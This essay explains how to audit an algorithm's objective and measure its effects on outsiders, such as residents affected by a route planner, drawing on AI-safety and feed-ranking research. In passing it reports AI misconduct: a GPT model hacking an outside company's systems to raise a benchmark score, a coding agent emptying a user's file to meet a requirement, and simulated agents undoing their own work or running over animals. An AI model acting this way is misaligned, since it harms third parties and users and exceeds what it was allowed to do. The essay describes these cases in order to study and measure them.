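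Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, where a system does something nobody asked for, are the obvious cases to test this on. Hilbert treats both as consequences of human intentions interacting with a training environment. One of his examples is a GPT model whose operators had disabled its safety controls and told it only to score well on a security benchmark. It broke into an outside company's systems to raise its score. In Hilbert's view, whoever gave a system its goal bears more responsibility when the system finds a harmful way to reach it.

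Human choices lie behind everything a machine-learning system does, almost by definition, since a thing nobody built, trained or switched on would not be a machine-learning system. But its behaviour doesn't necessarily express what anyone intended. For example, one agent learned to go to a particular spot when its trainers wanted it to collect a coin. The people responsible chose a reward and a set of levels, but none of them chose "go to that spot". Because the claim that such behaviour expresses human intentions allows the link between them to be as "attenuated" as necessary, it's hard to see what evidence could count against it.

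Hilbert is writing about who should pay for harm, and the weaker claim may be enough for that. The argument relies on foreseeability anyway, since under it people are liable for categories of harm they could have anticipated. (Hilbert has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.) For a tester, the layers are most useful as a list of people to ask for documents.

They also suggest writing down each party's objective and checking the system against each, rather than asking whose objective is the real one. The health-risk score matched the manufacturer's target but not the hospital's purpose, and both findings are worth reporting. OpenAI similarly distinguishes its own objective from the one it gives its models. It says that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of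 command, in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. A model could follow that chain perfectly and still leave humanity worse off, which would fail OpenAI's objective but not the one it gave the model.

None of Hilbert's layers belongs to the residents, or to anyone else who neither makes nor uses the system.

### Working back from behaviour

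If the documents are missing, or if a trained system may have learned an objective that differs from the documented one, the tester can try to infer the objective from the system's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward that would explain the behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behaviour that scores well on it.

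More than one reward always fits the observed behaviour. A reward that is the same for every action fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Doubling a reward does not change which actions score best. These cases are trivial, but other ambiguities matter a great deal to outsiders.

Suppose planner A scores routes only by travel time in minutes, while planner B adds one minute for every 100 homes the route passes. Lower scores are better.

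| Route | Homes passed | A, clear day | B, clear day | A, jam | B, jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Ring road | 50 | 24 | 24.5 | 29 | 29.5 |
| Residential street | 400 | 26 | 30 | 26 | 30 |

When the motorway is clear, planners A and B both rank it first, the ring road second and the residential street last. An auditor could watch a planner for a year under these conditions and still not know whether it takes the street's residents into account. When the motorway jams, A sends drivers down the residential street and B keeps them on the motorway.

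Even the jam only narrows the possibilities. B would also choose the residential street if it added less than a minute for every 200 homes, so an auditor who sees the planner send cars that way can conclude that it gives the residents little weight, but not that it gives them none. The auditor would need several well-chosen cases to estimate the weight more closely. This favours testing the system in situations where the candidate objectives would lead to different choices over relying on ordinary data, however much the company has. Researchers have used the same idea in experiments on whether trained models pursue their grader's wishes.

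### Auditing a language model's objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They try to make the ambiguity explicit by producing a range of rewards that fit the evidence and measuring how wide that range is. Earlier methods typically gave a single estimate.

The researchers first trained models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the right answer and could check whether their method recovered it. For each prompt, they collected one continuation from the model before this training and one from after. The method takes features of the text from the model's internal representation and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It also assumes that the trained model tends to prefer the higher-scoring text. If the first text's reward exceeds the second's by d, the probability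 of preferring the first is 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where α is a fixed number that sets how sharply preferences respond to the difference. Starting with no assumption about which features matter, the method uses the pairs to work out which sets of weights are plausible. It does this in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result.

The inferred reward scored the trained model's text higher than the original's in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. It was better at separating toxic from non-toxic texts. Given one of each, it would score them in the right order about 83% of the time for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. On a second task, where the hidden reward was helpfulness, it got about 73% of pairs right for both models.

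The most interesting test retrained the original model on the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing nonsense, such as the completion "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. An inferred objective can therefore look reasonable as a description but still produce very poor results when a system optimises it.

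Bou and colleagues' claim that a narrower range of plausible rewards shows less ambiguity deserves some caution. Running five rounds instead of one reduced their measure of the range's volume (the logarithm of a determinant) from −196 to −897, while accuracy on pairs stayed about the same, at 75% against 76%. If the method has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in that model's internal representation, this is only about 30% less variance per weight. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches, so if both versions saw the same data, the extra precision came from the approximation and not from the evidence.

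The uncertainty measure may be more useful as a warning. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, it distinguished the affected texts from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. An ordinary toxicity score reached only 0.55 to 0.58, though it wasn't designed for this task. Uncertainty also rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, but a model that adds up weighted features tends to do this whatever it has learned.

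Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum is too simple for complex behaviour, that the method depends on the quality of the features, and that they tested it on small and mid-sized models with a classifier in place of human judgement. Matching the true reward's effect on toxicity also doesn't show that the method has recovered the true reward, because two different rewards can produce the same improvement, just as planners A and B choose the same route on a clear day.

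The inferred reward has a more serious limit for people outside the objective. It depends only on the text of a single reply, so it cannot represent how much weight the model gives to what happens to anybody afterwards. An auditor of the planner would have the same problem if the data recorded minutes but not homes, because the residents could not appear in the inferred objective, however much or little the planner took them into account.

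## Measuring the effect on people outside the objective

After establishing the objective, the tester measures how the planner affects the people its objective leaves out. The tester lists the groups the planner affects, chooses an outcome for each and a baseline, estimates the difference, and reports how uncertain the estimate is. Early mistakes tend to be worse than late ones, because no statistical method can estimate the effect on a group that nobody listed.

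### Groups and outcomes

The planner affects the drivers who use it, the drivers who don't, bus passengers in the same queues, people on the residential street, people beside the main roads, and children walking to school. Non-users are the easiest to miss. The list should also include people in the places where traffic is diverted, because a tester who counted cars only in Leonia would miss any that speed bumps there had diverted through the next town.

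Each group needs its own outcome measure, such as cars per hour, minutes spent waiting to leave a driveway, or injuries. The tester should choose these measures before seeing the data, because otherwise it is tempting to report whichever one changed. Many researchers now publish their choices in advance, a practice called preregistration.

An average can also hide the people who are harmed. Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’, but…*, recall the dispute over Facebook's internal research on teenagers. One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, and 37% said it made them feel better. An average of these answers might well have shown a benefit.

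### Three baselines for one street

Suppose 300 cars an hour now use the residential street on weekday mornings. The planner's effect is the difference between that number and the number under some baseline.

| Baseline | Cars per hour under the baseline | Effect of the current planner |
|---|---|---|
| No planner | 120 | 180 more |
| Previous version | 400 | 100 fewer |
| A design that counts homes | 180 | 120 more |

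The company can truthfully say that its latest update took 100 cars an hour off the street, even if residents are also right that the planner put 180 an hour there.

A tester also has to say whether "no planner" means that only this company's product disappears or that every such product does. If only this one disappeared, most of its users would probably install a competitor's, and the street might still get 280 cars an hour, which would make the planner's effect 20 cars. The figure of 120 assumes that every such product disappears.

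The previous version is the natural baseline for a company deciding whether to release an update, but using it leaves out the harm that earlier versions already caused. Suppose traffic had instead risen from 120 to 300 cars over ten updates, each adding 18. No single increase would have stood out from ordinary daily variation, and the company could have approved all ten updates in good faith.

Comparing the planner with a different design comes closest to testing whether the harm was avoidable, but the comparison's usefulness depends on how good that design is. If the version that counts homes would add ten minutes to every trip, the 120 extra cars are little evidence that the harm was avoidable.

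### The same problem in AI safety

AI safety researchers met this choice when they tried to build agents that would not disrupt their surroundings. The idea was to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

reward for the task − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets the weight given to that change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed in small grid-like simulations that each obvious baseline gives the agent a bad incentive.

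One possible baseline for measuring side effects is the state of the world when the agent started. "Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" illustrates a problem with this baseline using a conveyor belt that carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so a penalty for irreversible changes gives the agent a reason to take it off the belt. Similarly, testers who compare today's traffic with traffic before a route planner's launch would wrongly count cars from a new housing estate as the planner's effect.

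Another option is to compare against the world as it would have been had the agent never acted. An agent penalised this way leaves the customer alone but may undo its own work. In one simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. A planner with this penalty would have a reason to undo any improvement it had made to the street.

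The third baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes both bad incentives, but a simple comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both states forward, with the agent doing nothing, and compare the two futures. For the same reason, a tester comparing two versions of the planner should run the test until drivers have had time to change their habits.

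The distance d needs a definition as well. An early proposal penalised the agent if it could no longer return to the baseline state, but on this measure breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all possible states s:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

S is the set of states, b is the baseline, c is the current state, and R(x; y) is higher the more easily the agent can get from x to y. Attainable utility replaces states with a set of reward functions, and asks how much the agent's ability to score well on each has changed:

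d = (1/N) × Σ |V(b) − V(c)|

N is the number of reward functions, and V is the best score the agent could get on each from the given state. The reasoning, as explained in *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, is that high-impact actions make many goals easier or harder to achieve. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single randomly generated reward function was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulations.

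These measures have an odd feature for anyone interested in outsiders, which is that they look at what the agent itself could still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead rewarded the agent for leaving other people well placed. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, its reward is

α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V estimates how well someone else could do from s′, P(V) is the probability that the estimate is right, and γ discounts the future. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's task against its effects on other people. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores other people. Another version counts only the person who would be worst off. A third uses the starting-state baseline again and gives no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start, so the agent avoids harm without setting out to do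 good. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen that doesn't finish the milk if others may need it.

This work is now mostly of historical interest, but the baseline problem remains relevant. Recent benchmarks for language-model agents usually check for a particular named harm instead of penalising change in general. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether a coding agent completed its task and whether it caused a named harm. In one case, the user asks for a script that merges one file into another and can safely run twice. The agent meets the second requirement by emptying the source file. Across 150 tasks, leading agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the named harm. The benchmark includes only tasks that had already led some weaker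 agent to cause the harm, so these figures are not everyday rates.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will use fuel to avoid killing animals. Nine models drove simulated tractors, and when an animal blocked the way, the model could run it over with no penalty or swerve, which usually used two units of fuel out of about two hundred. The share of animals killed ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so the deaths were not due to poor driving. When Brazilek and colleagues removed a line about morality from the instructions, all six reasoning models killed more than 84% of the animals. A measured effect can therefore depend heavily on the instructions the tester gives the system.

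### Designs for estimating an effect

Nobody can observe the same morning with and without the planner, so a tester has to estimate the missing half of the comparison.

A randomised experiment assigns people to versions of the system at random, so on average the groups differ only in the version they get. It therefore gives the best evidence of cause. But the company usually has to run the experiment, and it covers only the versions the company is willing to try.

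Test accounts (often called sock puppets) need no such cooperation. An auditor could request routes from a hundred addresses every five minutes and record how often the planner recommends the street. This would be good evidence of how the planner responds to given inputs, but it would not show how many real drivers request or follow those routes, or what residents experience. The planner may also respond differently to test accounts than to real users. Hilbert and colleagues cite an audit of YouTube in which recommendations from the data interface resembled those for a logged-out user with no history. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of systems open to the public, which used test accounts, automated collection of pages, volunteers' data and other methods. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a review of 176 audits, excluded 50 studies because the system was not public-facing.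 Such reviews therefore reveal little about hospital risk scores or a landlord's pricing software.

A natural experiment uses an accident or a rule that separates similar cases. The planner might go down for a morning, or a company might launch it in one city a year before another. Researchers can also use near-ties between routes. If the street is three seconds faster than the motorway on some mornings and three seconds slower on others, those mornings should be much alike apart from the recommendation. Comparing them would isolate the recommendation's effect on traffic, but only for near-ties.

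Restricted data can undermine any of these designs. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of systems that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, giving the auditor different levels of access. The auditor only had to compare results between groups, which is among the simplest tasks in the field, but common ways of trimming and anonymising personal records could still greatly increase the error. A margin of error based only on sample size does not include this added error.

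### When one person's treatment affects another

Ordinary randomised experiments assume that one person's treatment doesn't change anyone else's outcome. Traffic breaks this assumption.

Suppose 600 drivers an hour want to cross town. The motorway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars, and the residential street always takes 26. The company's old planner sends everyone by the motorway, which takes 32 minutes. The company then gives a random half of the drivers a new version that uses the street. The motorway now takes 20 + 6 = 26 minutes, the same as the street. The new version has saved every driver six minutes, but the company compares the two groups, finds no difference and concludes that it does nothing. The comparison also leaves out the residents, who were in neither group and now have 300 cars an hour driving past.

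Researchers call this interference, and the usual remedy is to randomise whole clusters, such as towns, so that most of the people who affect each other get the same version. Clusters can also be periods of time, as when Google's engineers switched entire cities between two routing algorithms from day to day. Neither approach removes all interference, because cars cross town boundaries and drivers remember routes from the day before.

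Clusters also make estimates less certain. If a tester surveys m people in each town, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same town, the variance of the result grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 towns, 500 residents surveyed in each, and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 26, so the 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 385 independent ones. Ignoring this would make the margin of error about five times too narrow. Brazilek and colleagues dealt with the same problem in their tractor study. Their models made 7,201 decisions, but decisions in the same shift share a map, so the statistical tests treat each shift as one observation, which leaves 30 per model.

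### How far a firm can move people

A tester may also want to know how much a company could do to people, and not only what it has done. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is a set of people, and z(u) is some fact about person u, such as the route she drives. F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm, and z_f(u) is what that fact would become under change f. The formula averages the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over everyone in U, then takes the largest average that any change in F could produce ("sup" means the least upper bound).

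For the planner, let U be 2,000 commuters, and let z(u) be 1 if commuter u uses the residential street and 0 if not. If the most disruptive change the company could make would alter that choice for 300 of them, the company's performative power is 300/2,000 = 0.15. *Performative Prediction* (2023) also uses traffic as an example, in a question about how much a platform can influence traffic patterns by changing its published predictions.

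A tester can use this measure without knowing the firm's objective or defining its market. Because P is the largest effect among all the possible changes, an experiment on any one of them gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues suggest getting such bounds from existing studies of how an item's position on the screen affects what people click. But a low bound doesn't show that P is small if the tested change was mild. Google's experiment altered under 2% of recommendations, so it is weak evidence of how far the company could shift traffic if it tried.

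Hardt and colleagues also show that a firm with little performative power can do little better than optimise on its existing data, while a firm with high performative power can gain by steering people towards behaviour that suits it. In their model, competition reduces this power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can end up with none.

The distance has gaps as a measure of harm to outsiders, though. It has no sign, so moving 300 cars off a street counts the same as moving them on to it. An average over a whole city can be tiny even when the traffic on one street is unbearable. The definition also covers only people who interact with the firm, which the residents don't. A tester could still include the residents in U and let z(u) be the traffic outside each house, which seems a sensible extension.

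### Experiments on feed ranking

Some of the best experiments are on feed ranking, partly because researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, without the platform's permission. Feeds mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. This objective leaves out what users say they want and how they come to feel about people with different politics.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies (0.24). Users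 felt worse about their opponents after reading them (0.17). They liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06), but liked its political tweets less (0.18).

Milli and colleagues then reranked the same twenty or so tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. Anger and partisanship fell, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so ranking by what users asked for did little for the people they disagreed with.

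Participants reacted to one tweet at a time, so the experiment can't show that the effects last. The algorithm also influenced the chronological baseline, since people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

Longer experiments have produced smaller effects and many null results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that several large studies on Facebook and Instagram tested changes such as a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts and less content from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. But in a 2025 experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts down the feed for ten days, and the gap between users' 0-to-100 ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 2.1 points. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism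 and Polarization* (2025) notes that moving such posts up had the opposite effect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain some of the earlier null results. In summer 2023, the study randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved an index of their political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect. The second group was about three times as large, so the difference wasn't due to a lack of participants.

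Their explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these activists after it was switched off. If so, a test that switches an algorithm off compares it with a world it has already changed, so a null result doesn't show that the algorithm never had an effect. Skipping only an agent's latest action has the same problem. Some caution is needed because the two groups differed from the start. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and such people may respond differently.

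Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or on affective polarisation (how much warmer people feel towards their own party than the other). Stray and colleagues did find an effect on affective polarisation in the longest of these experiments, which assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted things like constructive posts, reliable news or content that both parties might value. Together they reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 points. Only two of the five had a significant effect on their own. Users spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, and reported slightly worse experiences. The alternatives had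 no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

The polarisation result is statistically the weakest of the three significant results. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten outcomes, and if nothing had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The polarisation result is more believable than this suggests because all five estimates were in the same direction and Piccardi's experiment had produced a similar result.

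These results can all be true because they use different baselines, so any question about whether "the algorithm" polarises people needs to specify what it is being compared with. X's algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation compared with a chronological feed. The platforms' usual rankings seem to leave people slightly more polarised than a feed designed to reduce affective polarisation does.

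Interference also affects these experiments, because a user who sees fewer hostile posts will share fewer, which changes the feeds of people in the control group. If a platform changed everyone's feed, writers and politicians might also change what they post. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make the benefits larger, but acknowledge that their design can't estimate either one. All of these experiments also surveyed only users, so they would have missed any harm that hostile posts do to people who have never had an account.

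### Can one figure cover every kind of harm?

Hilbert and colleagues tried to summarise the whole field using 151 audits, from 33 studies, that reported how often a recommender or search engine produced "bad" results, meaning potentially harmful ones rather than ones a user merely disliked. More than half concerned YouTube. The harms included misinformation, political radicalisation, danger to children, discrimination and damage to mental health. On average 10.1% of recommendations were bad, though the median was 5.9%. Without three extreme cases, the average was 8.9%. The most extreme, at 94.9%, was a test of YouTube Kids that started from material already unsuitable for children. In the audits that also counted "good" recommendations, these made up about a quarter of results.

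To justify pooling, they tested whether the rate of bad recommendations differed by platform or by kind of harm, and found no significant difference. This is weak support for pooling, because one category had only 14 audits and the rates varied so widely that the test could have missed quite large differences.

The auditors also chose their own starting points, and many deliberately searched for things like "flat earth". Hilbert and colleagues at first found no significant effect of starting from good or bad content. After they removed four audits from a single study of children's channels, the rate was 3.3% when auditors started from good content and 10.5% when they started from bad. The pooled figure therefore depends partly on what auditors typed in, and an ordinary user's rate could be well above or below it.

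Even a reliable rate would not measure harm. Two feeds could both have a rate of 9%, one because it recommends dubious diet advice to adults and the other because it shows violent videos to toddlers. A peer reviewer compared the exercise to combining the health risks of rotten oranges and wormy apples, and Hilbert and colleagues replied that this was their intention. They also state that they make no judgement about severity or causation.

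Hilbert uses the 8–10% figure again in the 2026 article on responsibility, calling it directly comparable to the defect rates in food and drugs that trigger federal oversight. Both count items that failed an inspection, but a mouldy food sample and a misleading video may differ greatly in how often they hurt anyone. The figure is reasonable as a rough pooled rate at which auditors flagged the items they examined, but not as a measure of harm.

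### From a measured impact to the harm people suffer

The same gap between impact and harm exists for the planner. An extra 180 cars an hour is an impact. The harm might be that a carer arrives late or that parents stop letting their child cycle to school, but there might be very little harm if most of the houses are empty by half past seven.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) looked at how other fields came to assess impacts. They argue that an impact is a construct that people and institutions create to deal with harm, rather than something an assessor simply finds, so they have to agree on what counts. They warn that organisations could choose measures that make sense internally but are too distant from what people experience. They recommend defining impacts as close to the harms as possible, with the help of the people affected.

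For the planner, this means talking to the residents before choosing what to count. They might say that the traffic bothers them less than not knowing whether they will get out of the driveway in time. The tester should then record the longest wait of the week, which an hourly count of cars would miss.

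## Telling an intended effect from a side effect

Residents who can't get out of their driveways are equally stuck whether or not blocking them in raised the planner's score, but the difference matters for the remedy. If blocked driveways raised the score, a planner that learned from its results would tend to find new ways of blocking them after each fix. If they were a side effect, the objective would favour undoing a fix only if the fix also delayed drivers. The difference also matters for blame, because the law usually treats people who meant to do harm more severely than people who let it happen.

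### Would the agent still have done it?

A causal influence diagram shows a decision and its consequences. Decision nodes stand for what an agent chooses, chance nodes for facts it may influence but does not choose directly, and utility nodes for the quantities it tries to increase. An arrow means one node affects another, and an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. Each chance or utility node has a rule for how it depends on the nodes that point to it.

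Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use these diagrams to define intention. An agent intended an outcome of its action if, had that outcome been certain anyway, some other action would have been just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway.

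Another of the paper's examples is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. In the diagram, arrows run from Bob's decision to the insurance payment and from the payment to his utility. Another arrow runs from his decision to Alice's car, but none runs from the car to his utility. Suppose the garage is worth £8,000 and the policy pays £20,000. The fire then leaves Bob £12,000 better off.

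| What was going to happen anyway | Bob's gain if he starts the fire | Bob's gain if he doesn't | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £12,000 | £0 | |
| The insurance payment | £12,000 | £20,000 | Yes |
| The loss of the garage | £12,000 | £12,000 | Yes, as a means |
| The loss of Alice's car | £12,000 | £0 | No |

If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would rather keep the garage too. If lightning were about to burn the garage down and the insurer would still pay, he could get the same £12,000 without starting a fire. But if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still need the fire to get his money.

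In symbols, let U(a) be the utility the agent expects from its action a, and U(a′, o) the utility it would expect from another action a′ if the outcome o happened anyway. The agent intended o if, for some a′ it could have chosen,

U(a) ≤ U(a′, o)

For the route planner, the test gives the same result as the simpler definition of a side effect. The traffic on the street is a means, because if the cars were going to use the street whatever the planner recommended, another recommendation would do just as well. The blocked driveways are a side effect, because another recommendation would not do as well if they were the only thing certain to happen anyway.

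This simple version fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose Bob has two policies that pay £10,000 each. If one of them were certain to pay anyway, he would still gain by starting the fire, because the other payment is worth more than the garage. Checking the payments one at a time therefore suggests that he intended neither. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) illustrates this problem with a plane owner who has two policies. Ward and colleagues' full definition avoids it by looking for a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would remove the reason to act, and by including only the outcomes needed for that. The two payments form such a set. Alice's car is excluded because adding it makes no difference.

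The diagram alone can sometimes rule out intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. If the planner's utility depends only on travel time, no such path runs through the blocked driveways. Such a path doesn't prove intention, though, because the outcome may affect the agent's utility too little to be a reason for acting.

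### Testing behaviour instead of beliefs

This definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which a tester often can't observe. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which the tester makes the outcome certain and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always responds to a change in its surroundings with the best available behaviour and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

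They apply it to the agent that ignored the coin when researchers moved it. When researchers put the coin directly in front of that agent, so that collecting it was unavoidable, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so it had intended to get the coin.

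Ward and colleagues also tried the test in a handful of demonstrations on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

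In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. The apple case was a control, which showed that GPT-4 wasn't simply reacting to extra words. When GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, so it had intended the user to say "monkey" as well as "banana".

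This version suits the route planner because a tester can change its inputs. If the planner accepts data about blocked driveways, the tester can mark every driveway on the street as blocked and see whether the planner's recommendations change.

### A side effect of what?

Ashton (2022) argues in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* that an algorithm can have side effects only relative to a known purpose and a map of what causes what. Medicine already defines a drug's side effects this way, as the reactions other than the one it is meant to produce.

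He lists the outcomes the algorithm was meant to produce, adds every intermediate outcome they require, and treats whatever else the algorithm causes as a side effect. The intermediate outcomes count as intended because otherwise people could excuse anything they did along the way by pointing to their final goal. This procedure sorts the planner's effects into the same groups as before. If the planner makes a driver late, it has failed to produce its intended outcome, so the lateness isn't a side effect.

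Which effects count as side effects depends on the system's purpose. Suppose a city used the same software to clear the motorway for ambulances. Taking cars off the motorway would then be the aim and the drivers' shorter journeys a side effect, even though the same cars would be on the same street. If the intended, specified and realised objectives differ, the tester therefore has to repeat the procedure for each one.

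AI safety researchers have often used "side effect" more loosely. On Ashton's reading, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counts any negative effect that the reward function leaves out as a side effect. That would include the traffic on the street, even though it is a means. He worries that calling a harm a side effect reduces people's responsibility for it.

It can be harder to work out what causes what than to identify the system's purpose. Twitter's algorithm showed users angrier tweets than a chronological feed did. Anger may make people reply, which would make it a means to engagement. Or elections may make people angry and also make them reply, which would make the anger a side effect of choosing posts about elections. Angry posts attract more replies either way, so ordinary data can't show which explanation is right. An auditor could look for users who don't reply when they are angry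 and check whether the algorithm, once it has learned this about them, still ranks hostile posts above calmer ones on the same subjects. If it stops doing so, anger was probably a means to engagement.

### Legal definitions for algorithms

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adapts the criminal law of England and the United States into definitions that someone could apply to a program. An agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

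- It could have acted differently.
- It is able to observe or infer the result.
- It foresees that its action can cause the result.
- The result is its aim.

A result can be intended even if it is unlikely. An assassin who hits a target from so far away that a miss was probable still intended to kill. A result is also intended if it is a necessary means to a person's goal. In the English case of *Smith* (1960), a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

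The fourth condition can also be met by what Ashton calls implicit aim, where the agent had other options that it could foresee were less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this as a description of what courts do when they can't know what someone was thinking, as when a person fires a loaded gun at someone's head. But it seems much too broad. The motorway was less likely to block a driveway, so a planner able to foresee the blockage would directly intend it, along with every other avoidable harm it could foresee. Almost no effects would then count as side effects. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) restate the definition without this alternative and require the result to be the agent's goal.

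Without that clause, the definition has the opposite problem. A plane owner who bombs the plane to collect the insurance doesn't directly intend the passengers' deaths if killing them was neither the aim nor a means to it. Likewise, Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car on Ward and colleagues' test. Yet the owner was as certain of the deaths as of the explosion, and most people would think "I only wanted the money" a poor excuse.

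In law, a person can intend a result they didn't want if they knew it was virtually certain to follow. This is called oblique intent. In England and Wales, *R v Woollin* allows a jury to infer intent to kill or seriously injure on this basis only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this.

A further problem arises if the bomb is unreliable. In Ashton's version, it has a 1.5% chance of going off, so the deaths are far from certain when the owner plants it. But if the bomb does go off and the owner collects the money, the passengers are certain to have died. His definition therefore covers any side effect that is almost certain to follow either from the action itself or from the success of the plan:

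P(side effect | action) > C, or P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

C is a threshold for "almost certain", which Ashton leaves open. For the unreliable bomb, the first probability is 1.5% and the second is 100%. For the planner, suppose that on only 30% of mornings enough drivers follow the recommendation to use the street, and that they block the driveways on 98% of those mornings. The chance of a blockage on a given morning is about 29%, but 98% if the plan works. One can apply the first condition without knowing the agent's utility function or exactly what it intended.

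Ward and colleagues say that their test covers only direct intent, which seems to be the right reply to the objection that it excuses Bob. The test explains why he started the fire, but whether he should pay for Alice's car is a separate question. Conversely, a surgeon who knows that an operation will seriously injure the patient may intend the injury on some definitions, but Ashton notes that the law excuses it on grounds unrelated to intent.

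Oblique intent is hard to apply to software used on a large scale. Suppose each diverted trip has one chance in a million of injuring a pedestrian. No single recommendation is anywhere near virtually certain to cause an injury, but over five million trips the chance of at least one is above 99%. If the relevant action is launching the planner, the company obliquely intends to injure someone, but the same reasoning would apply to every bus company. Recklessness is probably a better category for harms like this, since it depends partly on whether the risk was justified. The blocked driveways don't raise this problem if the same people are affected on most mornings.

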